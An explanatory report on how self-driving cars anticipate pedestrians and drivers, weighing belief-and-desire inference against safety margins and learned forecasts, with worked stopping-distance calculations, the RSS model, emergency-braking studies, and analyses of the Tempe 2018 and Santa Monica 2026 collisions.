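# Predicting pedestrian and driver behaviour from inferred beliefs and desires in autonomous driving

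## How a self-driving car anticipates other people

In an autonomous vehicle (AV), software does all the driving within set conditions, without relying on a person to intervene. Robotaxis are the best-known kind. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), by the robotaxi operator Waymo, puts the company's total at well over 100 million fully autonomous miles. An AV shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and much of the difficulty of driving lies in judging what these road users will do next. The AV may need to judge whether a pedestrian will step out, whether a driver will change lanes, or whether a cyclist has noticed it.

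Human drivers constantly predict what other people will do, partly by considering what those people want and believe. Some researchers propose that a self-driving car's software should do something similar, estimating what people nearby know, want and are paying attention to, and using those estimates to predict their movements. Others think a car can manage without such estimates, either by always leaving room to stop or by learning from recordings how people tend to move.

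### From sensors to a forecast

The classical design divides driving into steps that run in order, many times a second. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type and a position. Tracking links each object in one snapshot to the same object in the next. Prediction forecasts every road user's trajectory, which is a path with times attached. Planning uses those forecasts to choose the car's own trajectory, and a control layer converts it into steering, throttle and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) puts the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast reaches, at several seconds.

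The later steps depend on tracking. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm between sightings a tenth of a second apart, and the software can work out that she is walking, and in which direction, only by matching both sightings to the same person. Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020), in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I*, judged detection and tracking mature enough to build on, though tracking had failed two years earlier in the seconds before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

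A self-driving car anticipates other people by predicting where they will move. The simplest forecast extends their current motion in a straight line. This works tolerably for a car on a motorway but fails for a pedestrian standing at a kerb, because it predicts that she will never move. Working systems therefore forecast several possible futures and assign a probability to each. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes the method used by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The software draws the scene from above, with the robotaxi at the centre and about 60 layers of information. One layer might mark whether a pedestrian is holding a phone, since people holding phones tend to behave differently. A neural network uses this picture to predict a set of possible paths, each with a probability, for every moving road user up to about eight seconds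 ahead. It updates these predictions every tenth of a second.

The planner can use these probabilities to respond in proportion to the risk. If the network estimates a one-in-ten chance that a pedestrian will step out, easing off the accelerator delays the passengers by about a second. Braking hard at every kerb with the same odds would make the car unpleasant to ride in and alarming for drivers behind.

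The phone layer also shows how easily information about a person can get lost between steps. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a perception module typically passes on only a box and a class label for each object. The prediction step cannot use a pedestrian's head direction, her phone or the bus stop behind her unless an engineer has designed the interface to carry that information. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem one step later, where prediction modules produce forecasts that planners cannot use effectively. Such problems are one reason for the move to end-to-end systems, which train the steps together towards the final driving decision.

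Many of the end-to-end systems that Guan and colleagues survey still contain learned perception and prediction components. In the design that Waymo described in December 2025, one learned model predicts what other road users will do and also generates the AV's own trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then checks.

### What two seconds of warning are worth

Suppose an AV is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) when a pedestrian steps into its path 15 m ahead. The software takes 0.5 s to react, and the brakes then slow the car at 7 m/s², which is hard braking. A car at speed *v* that reacts in time *t* and brakes at rate *a* needs a distance

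*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

to stop. Here that comes to 19.5 m, and the car has 15. It covers 6.7 m before the brakes act, which leaves 8.3 m for braking, so it reaches her at √(13.4² − 2 × 7 × 8.3), or about 8 m/s (18 mph). At a lower starting speed the outcome changes completely:

| Speed when she steps out | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 12.8 m | hits her at about 18 mph |
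| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | stops with 0.5 m to spare |
| 20 mph | 4.5 m | 5.7 m | stops with nearly 5 m to spare |

Pedestrians usually survive being hit at 18 mph, but they can be seriously injured. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted risk formulas to 202 American crashes. For a pedestrian and a vehicle at the sample's averages, the estimated risk of serious injury is about 15% at 18 mph and 50% at 30 mph. The study excluded pedestrians under 16, so these figures do not cover children.

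Faster reactions would only partly solve the problem. To stop from 30 mph within 15 m, the car would have to start braking about 0.16 s after the pedestrian's first step. Britain's official stopping distances assume that human drivers take 0.67 s to react, and the road-safety charity Brake cites a finding by the research organisation TRL that the average is 1.5 s. A driver who took 1.5 s would reach the pedestrian before starting to brake.

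Slowing down before the pedestrian steps out does work. At a gentle 2 m/s², going from 30 to 20 mph takes about 2.2 s and 25 m, so the car has to start slowing about 40 m from where she will step out, while she is still on the pavement. She may then be moving no differently from someone waiting for a friend. The reason to slow therefore has to come from a rule that applies at every kerb, statistics about similar places, or an estimate of what she is thinking.

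AVs already slow in advance for some of these reasons. Waymo's *Most experienced urban driver* (2021) mentions slowing before a crosswalk hidden from the car's sensors and recognising that pedestrians are likely to be near vehicles with open doors. Neither requires the car to infer what a particular person believes.

### One pedestrian at a kerb

A pedestrian is standing on a kerb across the road from a bakery. Her desire, or goal, is what she is trying to reach or bring about, in this case getting to the bakery. Her beliefs are what she takes to be true, such as that no car is coming, and they may be false. Her attention is what she is looking at or listening to at that moment, perhaps her phone. Her awareness is whether she has noticed a particular car.

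Where a pedestrian is looking can be a poor guide to whether she is aware of the car. She may have glanced up three seconds ago, noticed it and gone back to her phone, or she may be facing it while thinking about something else.

A pedestrian's intention is the action she has settled on, such as crossing now or waiting, given what she believes and wants. An intention involves commitment, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman among others, so it is more than a strong desire. She can want a loaf of bread all afternoon without intending to cross in the next two seconds, which is the period the car has to forecast correctly.

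Traffic researchers often use the word "intention" differently, which makes their results easy to misread. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, found that "intention prediction" and "action prediction" are about equally common in the literature, and that both nearly always mean forecasting what the pedestrian will do. They distinguish the two by treating an intention as a state of mind that nobody can observe directly, and crossing as an event that anyone can see. But in their own example, a person wants to visit a shop across the road and may use the lights or look for a gap in the traffic, while the "intention" stays constant throughout. That constant state is a desire, and an algorithm could estimate it perfectly and still not forecast whether the person will step out in front of this car.

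Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sets out one mainstream account of how people do this. Because they can't observe one another's minds directly, they form hypotheses about them, much as scientists do about things too small to see. A self-driving car's software would have to do the same from the movements it detects in camera images and laser returns.

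The same movement can come from different states of mind. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a person at a bus stop who steps into the road to see whether the bus is coming. A forecast based on trajectory alone may treat that step as the start of a crossing. Standing still is also ambiguous. A pedestrian at the kerb may have seen the car and be letting it pass, or she may not have seen it and be finishing a text message before she walks. Her trajectory is the same in both cases until she moves.

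People with the same desire also act differently when their beliefs differ. If two people want to reach the bakery across the road, one may step out because she thinks the approaching car will stop, while the other waits because he thinks it will not. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017) reports a pattern consistent with this on real streets. Pedestrians whose head movements and attention indicated that they wanted to cross did not always do so. They were less likely to cross where there was no designated crossing, and where there was no traffic signal they mostly crossed when the driver slowed or stopped. A natural interpretation is that a slowing car changes what the pedestrian believes about the driver but not the desire to cross. The findings also fit a simpler explanation, that people just respond to slowing cars, in which case a forecaster gains nothing by including belief.

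### Three ways to anticipate

The choice between those readings divides two of the three main approaches. The remaining one tries to avoid the question.

Keeping a margin and braking means driving so that the car can stop in time for anyone who moves within assumed limits, whatever their reasons. Similarly, under Rule 126 of *The Official Highway Code*, British drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear.

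A model can learn from recorded traffic by training on very large amounts of driving data to find whatever patterns forecast movement, without explicitly modelling anyone's mental state. Nobody has to label the data by hand because the recordings show where things actually moved, as Zoox's head of prediction told Amazon Science.

Predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires means estimating what a particular person knows and wants, then forecasting what someone in that state would do. The estimate usually comes from inverse planning, which is reasoning backwards from observed actions to the mental states that would have produced them. Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Knowing me, knowing you* that cars need this ability, and give the example of children walking to school who spot an ice cream van across the road and dart towards it.

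The ice cream van example is a good argument against forecasting from past motion alone, because the children's earlier walk gives no sign of the dash. It is a weaker argument against learning from recordings in general. If a network's input includes ice cream vans and it has trained on enough examples of children near them, it could learn to expect the dash without representing anybody's wish for ice cream. Zoox's 60 layers already include much more than past motion. Cuzzolin and colleagues argue that models going straight from observations to actions have proved insufficient, though how far that still holds is an empirical question. A car can also combine the approaches by using a learned forecast and keeping a margin in case the forecast is wrong.

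Researchers disagree about whether anyone can infer mental states from the outside. To test an intention estimator, they need to know what the pedestrians in their videos intended, and they generally don't. For PIE, a widely used set of traffic videos, people watched clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, and the average of their answers became the label. An algorithm that matches these labels perfectly has learned to agree with the viewers. Rasouli and Kotseruba caution that such labels are only estimates of what the pedestrians intended.

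Researchers also disagree about whether inferring mental states, if a car can do it, improves its predictions. If a pedestrian's gaze, her phone and her distance from the kerb already predict whether she will step out, inferring her beliefs from the same cues may add nothing. Inferred beliefs would help most in situations that look unlike anything in the training data but call for the same reasoning about people.

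Developers usually try to show that a system is safe with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stopping-distance arithmetic is easy to include and anybody can check it, though it is only as good as the limits it assumes on how people move. A claim that the software can tell when a pedestrian has noticed the car needs evidence of error rates, and the kind of error matters. Mistaking an aware pedestrian for an unaware one makes the car slow unnecessarily, while the opposite mistake could leave it doing 30 mph when the pedestrian steps out.

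## The case for keeping a margin and braking

A regulator or a court can check a car's stopping distance, but not a pedestrian's belief that the road is clear. If the software estimates a 97% chance that she has noticed the car, no instrument can confirm that she did. Asking her later helps little, because people do not always remember what they saw just before a near miss. Supporters of keeping a margin conclude that a car's safety should rest on speeds, distances and braking limits.

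Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, added a statistical argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. Simulation has a similar weakness, because a simulator that matches reality for one version of the software may not capture how human drivers react when a new version behaves oddly.

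Their conclusion depends heavily on the thousandfold target. US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). A fleet that drove about 270 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that it beats that average. Robotaxi companies can drive that far, but not after every software update. It therefore helps if part of the safety argument comes from calculations that software updates don't change.

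### Braking at the last moment

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking, now common on new cars, works without inferring what the pedestrian believes or wants. The system uses cameras, and often radar, to detect a person in or near the car's path, and it brakes if the driver does not. It usually decides when to brake based on the time to collision. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, defines this as the time left before impact if the car and the person both keep their present speed and course. A car closing at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) on someone 20 m ahead has a time to collision of about 1.5 s.

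The system can wait surprisingly long before braking. A car braking at rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which it would cover in *v*/2*a* seconds if it did not slow down. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, full braking prevents the impact only if it starts at least that many seconds before the car would hit the pedestrian. For braking at 7 m/s², this is 0.8 s at 25 mph and 1.9 s at 60 mph. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.1 m in 0.8 s and 2.7 m in 1.9 s. At 25 mph, the system can wait until she is about a metre from the point of impact, when she is almost certainly in the road. At 60 mph, it has to brake while she may still be on the pavement and about to stop.

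Braking earlier would save more people, but it would also cause more false alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the pedestrians a car passes is about to walk in front of it, and that the trigger fires wrongly for one in 1,000 of the others. For each person in danger, the car will brake hard for about ten who are not. Every false alarm risks a collision from behind, and a driver who has had several may switch the system off. A late trigger avoids most false alarms, because by then the system can judge the danger almost entirely from the pedestrian's position.

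### Its effect on real crashes

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars with and without the system on models where it was optional. Cars with it had 25–27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29–30% fewer that caused injury. In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body where Cicchino works, broke down nearly 650 of the crashes by conditions. Equipped cars had 32% lower odds of a pedestrian crash in daylight and 33% lower odds under artificial light. There was no difference on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

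A much larger study found a smaller effect. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) estimated that emergency braking for pedestrians reduced frontal injury crashes with people outside vehicles by 9% (95% confidence interval 3–14%). The study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which pools data from carmakers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Emergency braking for cars ahead cut rear-end crashes by 49%. PARTS counted cyclists as well as pedestrians, and not every system can detect cyclists, which may partly explain why the effect was smaller than in Cicchino's study. Neither study supports treating emergency braking as a solution to pedestrian deaths.

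According to NHTSA, 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) analysed 5,894 test-track trials with 212 vehicles in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*. On average, automatic emergency braking could avoid the dummy at closing speeds below 67 km/h by day, but only below 49 km/h at night with dipped headlights. With full-beam headlights, the systems performed about as well at night as by day. In AAA's night tests at 40 km/h, none of the cars tested in 2019 avoided a dummy, but their 2024 and 2025 successors avoided it in 60% of runs, with large differences among the four models.

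These night-time failures happen largely because the car does not detect the pedestrian. Better headlights would help with that, but knowing what pedestrians tend to believe would not. The problem also applies only partly to AVs, since many carry lidar, which supplies its own light.

A more recent result is harder to attribute to poor detection. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 7,447 injury crashes and found that cars with pedestrian braking were unusually common among those that hit people aged 15 to 19. PARTS could not explain why. It suggested that teenagers may take more risks and so give the sensors less time, but the data can't show whether that is right. If it is, a braking system that waits for someone to enter the road will keep failing to protect them, and a car that expected teenagers to behave this way would do better. The study also could not determine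 whether lighting matters, because it would have needed nearly 50% more crashes to detect an effect of the size it saw.

### The US rule

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking for both vehicles and pedestrians on new cars and light trucks. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. A car must stop without touching a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness. The rule also tests for false alarms by checking that the car does not brake hard when driven over a steel plate or between two parked vehicles, but neither of these tests includes a person standing at the kerb.

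Carmakers must comply with the automatic emergency braking rule by September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the deadline to September 2031. Its announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the delay is not final, and the public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA said that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It also asked for evidence on false alarms and the danger of unexpected braking. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had already petitioned a federal court to review the rule.

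Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposed delay to automatic emergency braking in new cars unnecessary and hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of AVs, since AVs also rely on automatic braking (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

Until the rule takes effect, the main industry-wide commitment is a voluntary one that 20 carmakers made in 2016. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met it, but the standard is easy to meet. A system can qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, and the tests involve another vehicle, not a pedestrian.

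### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Emergency braking is a backup for a human driver, and it acts in the last second or two. An AV controls its own speed all the time, so it can keep enough room that it rarely needs to brake hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model specifies how much room is enough.

No rule can prevent every crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore aims only to ensure that the AV never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

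The simplest rule covers following another car. Suppose the AV is travelling at speed *v*₁ behind a car travelling at *v*₂. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes anyone will, at rate *B*. The AV takes a response time *ρ* to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating at its limit, *a*, throughout that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, which its maker guarantees. The minimum safe distance follows in four steps:

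1. During the response time the AV travels *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*².
2. By then its speed has risen to *v*₁ + *aρ*, so it needs a further (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/2*b* to stop.
3. The lead car travels *v*₂²/2*B* before it stops.
4. The gap must cover the difference between the AV's total distance and the lead car's.

This gives the minimum following distance:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*

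If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough if the AV is moving faster than the car ahead when the AV starts braking, and brakes more gently, because the gap then keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose an AV is following another car and both are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The AV has a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration limit of 3 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². If the AV accelerates at its limit during the response time, it covers 10.4 m and reaches 21.5 m/s before it starts to brake, then needs another 57.8 m to stop. The lead car stops in 25 m, so the AV has to keep 68.2 − 25 = 43.2 m back.

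If the lead car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², it needs 33.3 m to stop, and the required gap falls to 34.8 m. The cars, the road and the AV's own abilities are the same in both calculations. The only change is an assumption about how hard a stranger will brake:

| Assumed hardest braking by the lead car | Required gap | Gap in seconds at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 m/s² | 34.8 m | 1.7 |
| 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 2.2 |
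| 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 |
| stops dead, as in a crash | 68.2 m | 3.4 |

The margin thus rests on assumptions about what other people will do. The AV can measure both speeds, and its maker can test its response time, acceleration limit and braking. But the lead car's hardest braking depends on its tyres and its driver. If the AV keeps a 34.8 m gap and the lead car brakes harder than assumed, at 8 m/s², the AV could hit it at about 8 m/s (18 mph). That would happen only if the AV were accelerating when the lead car braked and then managed only 4 m/s² itself. If the AV braked at 7 m/s², it would stop with room to spare.

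A mathematical proof can't remove this dependence. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that cars following the RSS rule for distance ahead and behind do not collide, provided everyone stays within the assumed limits. Choosing those limits is partly a social decision. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted developers to agree on the limits with regulators.

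Even so, an assumed braking limit is much easier to examine than an estimate of someone's state of mind. It is a single published number that applies to every driver, and anyone with recordings of real traffic can count how often drivers exceed it. Raising the limit from 8 to 10 m/s² for caution also adds only 5 m to the gap in this case. But longer gaps invite other drivers to cut in, and an AV that drops back each time to restore its margin can annoy the drivers behind it. RSS is meant to avoid such over-defensive driving because it could confuse other drivers and block traffic.

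### Pedestrians who may be out of sight

The standard IEEE 2846-2022 lists the kinds of assumption that safety models need. It goes through common situations, such as following a car, driving alongside one or approaching a place where part of the road is hidden. For each, it identifies the limits on other road users' behaviour that a safety model should consider, such as how hard a driver may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move. The standard does not set values for these limits, so each developer has to choose and defend its own. It covers only these assumptions, and other standards deal with the safety of the whole vehicle.

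The top speed assumed for a pedestrian is critical when something blocks the AV's view. If a parked van hides part of the pavement, the AV cannot know whether anyone is behind it. A model of this kind assumes that someone may be there and limits the AV's speed so that it could still respond if they emerged at that top speed.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the top speed. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from just beyond the van and becomes visible when she is a distance *s* from the AV's path. If she moves at speed *u*, she reaches the path after *s*/*u* seconds. The AV must either stop before it reaches her or get past that point first. It can always do one or the other if its speed is no more than

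*v* = 2*a*(*s*/*u* − *t*)

where *a* is now its braking rate and *t* its reaction time. With braking at 7 m/s², a reaction time of 0.5 s and a distance of 2 m, the AV can pass the van at 29 mph if the hidden pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s. If she might jog at 2 m/s, the limit is 16 mph. For a child running at 3 m/s it is 5 mph, and at 4 m/s there is no safe speed, because the child reaches the AV's path before the brakes act. The calculation leaves out the case where she runs into the side of the AV.

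Children can run at 4 m/s, so a developer that wants its cars to use streets with parked vans has to assume that a child will not run out from behind one at full speed. Human drivers make the same assumption without stating it.

### Worst-case reachable sets

The most cautious version of this approach considers everything that each road user could physically do. A reachable set contains every position that someone could occupy at a particular moment, given limits on their speed and acceleration. For a pedestrian who can move at up to 3 m/s in any direction, it is a circle whose radius grows by 3 m every second. The planner looks for a trajectory that stays clear of every set at every moment. If it finds one, no collision can happen as long as everyone stays within those limits, whatever they want or believe.

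The sets grow quickly. A car in the next lane travelling at 20 m/s, able to accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s², could be anywhere along a 22 m stretch of road after two seconds and a 79 m stretch after four. Since it could also change lanes, its set soon covers the AV's lane as well. In a city, the circles around people on the pavement reach the traffic lane in under a second. The van calculation then applies to people in plain view, and the AV would have to pass everyone standing 2 m from its path at 5 mph in case they started running. On a busy shopping street, it could have to drive at walking pace the whole way or not move at all.

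Researchers have found two partial remedies. One is to check only as far ahead as the AV needs to stop, which takes a few seconds at town speeds. The AV follows its preferred trajectory as long as it always has a safe emergency stop available, so it never needs a trajectory that stays clear for eight seconds. But it still crawls past people close to its path. The other is to shrink the sets by assuming that people obey traffic law, so that oncoming cars stay on their own side and pedestrians do not cross against a red light. But some pedestrians do, and the smaller sets do not protect them.

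To pass people at an ordinary speed, an AV therefore has to treat some of their possible actions as too unlikely to prepare for. Setting one limit for everybody is a crude way to do this, since it treats a man unloading a van and a child chasing a ball the same.

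## What crash investigations and fleet records show

If a self-driving car only has to keep a safe distance and brake in time, its collisions with pedestrians should result from failing to detect them or failing to brake for them. If it also has to understand people, some collisions should happen because it misjudged what a pedestrian would do, even though it had detected her and had room to stop. Investigators have described two collisions, one fatal and one minor, in enough detail to check which happened. Waymo also publishes crash counts covering hundreds of millions of driverless miles.

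### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting, the speed limit was 45 mph, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away.

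The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept her in view from then on, but its classification of her kept changing:

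| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown | switches between stationary and moving along that lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the lane to the left |
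| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the usual goal for its type of object and from its tracking history, meaning its previously detected positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, got the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the history. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It gave pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's velocity if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

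Discarding the history was a serious tracking failure because her movement was easy to forecast. She walked roughly 9 m between first detection and impact, at a steady 1.6 m/s. Extending that motion in a straight line would have put her in the SUV's lane. The SUV was 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact and needed about 39 m to stop, assuming a 0.5 s reaction time and braking at 7 m/s². It could have started reacting as late as two seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

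The software's assumptions about her goal failed separately. At 3.9 seconds and again at 2.5 seconds, it had kept the same classification long enough to have a little history to use. Both times it forecast that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

The software was already predicting from desires in a crude way. It assigned the pedestrian a goal based on the category it had put her in, and kept that goal while she moved sideways across the road. Inverse planning would instead infer the goal from her movement, treating the sideways motion as evidence that she wanted to reach the far side. But it requires a record of her movement, which the software kept deleting.

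The third failure was in the braking policy. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held off braking for one second, a feature Uber called action suppression. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, though nothing alerted her when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the SUV gently. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

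When the software recognised the emergency, the SUV was about 22 m from her at 43 mph. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. Police estimated that the SUV could brake at 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m. Both figures assume that the brakes act instantly, so stopping in time was barely possible. Under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the SUV would still have hit her at more than 30 mph even without the pause.

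The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its operators. Uber's software relied on operators in the situations it handled worst, but the company did little to check that they were paying attention.

### What ordinary emergency braking might have done

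The Volvo's factory-installed pedestrian emergency braking was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done. It ran 20 versions of the crossing with different walking speeds and angles, and assumed the driver did nothing. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the expected impact. In 17 versions the SUV missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

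The simulation is strong evidence for keeping a margin and braking, since Volvo's system did not infer what the pedestrian wanted or believed. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the real system could easily have done worse. The car was a 2017 model travelling at nearly 44 mph, slightly above the 43 mph limit of its pedestrian function, and even the 2019 models did badly in AAA's night tests. Uber's radar and lidar, however, had both detected her more than five seconds before impact. The simulation therefore gives a fair idea of what simple braking could achieve with detection that early, provided the software also recognised that she was crossing.

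Inferring the pedestrian's beliefs would have added little. In the video, she gives no sign of having noticed the SUV until she looks over her shoulder towards it about one second before the collision. An estimate of her awareness would therefore have agreed with the straight-line forecast that she would keep walking. A wrong estimate would have made things worse, because software that assumed she had seen the SUV and wanted to avoid it might have expected her to stop. The NTSB found that drugs had possibly impaired her perception and judgement, which is a reason to be careful with any model that assumes people act sensibly.

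### How many crashes better perception would prevent

Tempe is only one crash, and Uber's software was an early test version. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) at IIHS made a broader estimate in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* They classified the driver errors behind more than 5,000 police-reported American crashes. They then imagined that every car was self-driving and assumed that this would prevent only the crashes caused purely by a failure to perceive something (24% of the total) and those involving an incapacitated driver, such as one who was drunk or asleep (10%).

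About two-thirds of the crashes remained. In some, a driver had misjudged what another road user was about to do, and in others the driver was speeding, following too closely or making a bad evasive manoeuvre.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a coalition that includes self-driving companies, objected that the researchers had wrongly assumed developers could not program cars to avoid the more complex errors. It estimated from the study's figures that about 72% of the crashes were avoidable.

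The coalition has a good point about speeding, which a developer can prevent by setting a limit. Misjudging other people is harder to prevent because there is no setting for it. Mueller and colleagues meant their estimate as a warning about what would happen if developers addressed only perception, so it is compatible with the coalition's position. But the study doesn't show that a car has to infer beliefs to avoid the remaining crashes. A driver who misjudged a gap in traffic could have avoided the crash by reading the other driver better or by waiting for a bigger gap.

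### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account from video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed the road quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph school zone.

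*ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened NHTSA's own investigation, describes the scene a little differently, with the girl running out from behind a double-parked SUV. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles nearby. In both accounts, an SUV stood between her and the approaching car. She had got out on the side facing away from the Waymo, so its sensors probably could not see the open door either.

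KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to Waymo, its car detected the girl as she emerged and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo calls this reference driver NIEON, which stands for non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict. The model simulates this driver in the car's place and calculates the outcome. Waymo's researchers fitted the reaction times to recordings of people in real crashes and near misses. The simulated driver reacts once events have clearly departed from what a driver would have expected, so it reacts quickly when a child bursts into view and more slowly when a hazard develops gradually. It then takes the kind of evasive action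 that people usually take.

If the car and the simulated driver both brake at 7 m/s², the difference between 6 mph and 14 mph comes from the driver starting to brake only about 0.3 s later. A computer with sensors on the roof could plausibly start braking that much sooner than a person.

The comparison begins with the car already doing 17 mph, so it measures only how well the car responded once the girl appeared. NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before then, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A car can respond much better than the simulated driver and still have been going too fast.

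If the girl had appeared at the same distance in front of a car doing 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. A car that brakes from 17 mph to 6 mph could have stopped completely within the distance it used if it had started from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. A slower car also travels less far before its brakes act.

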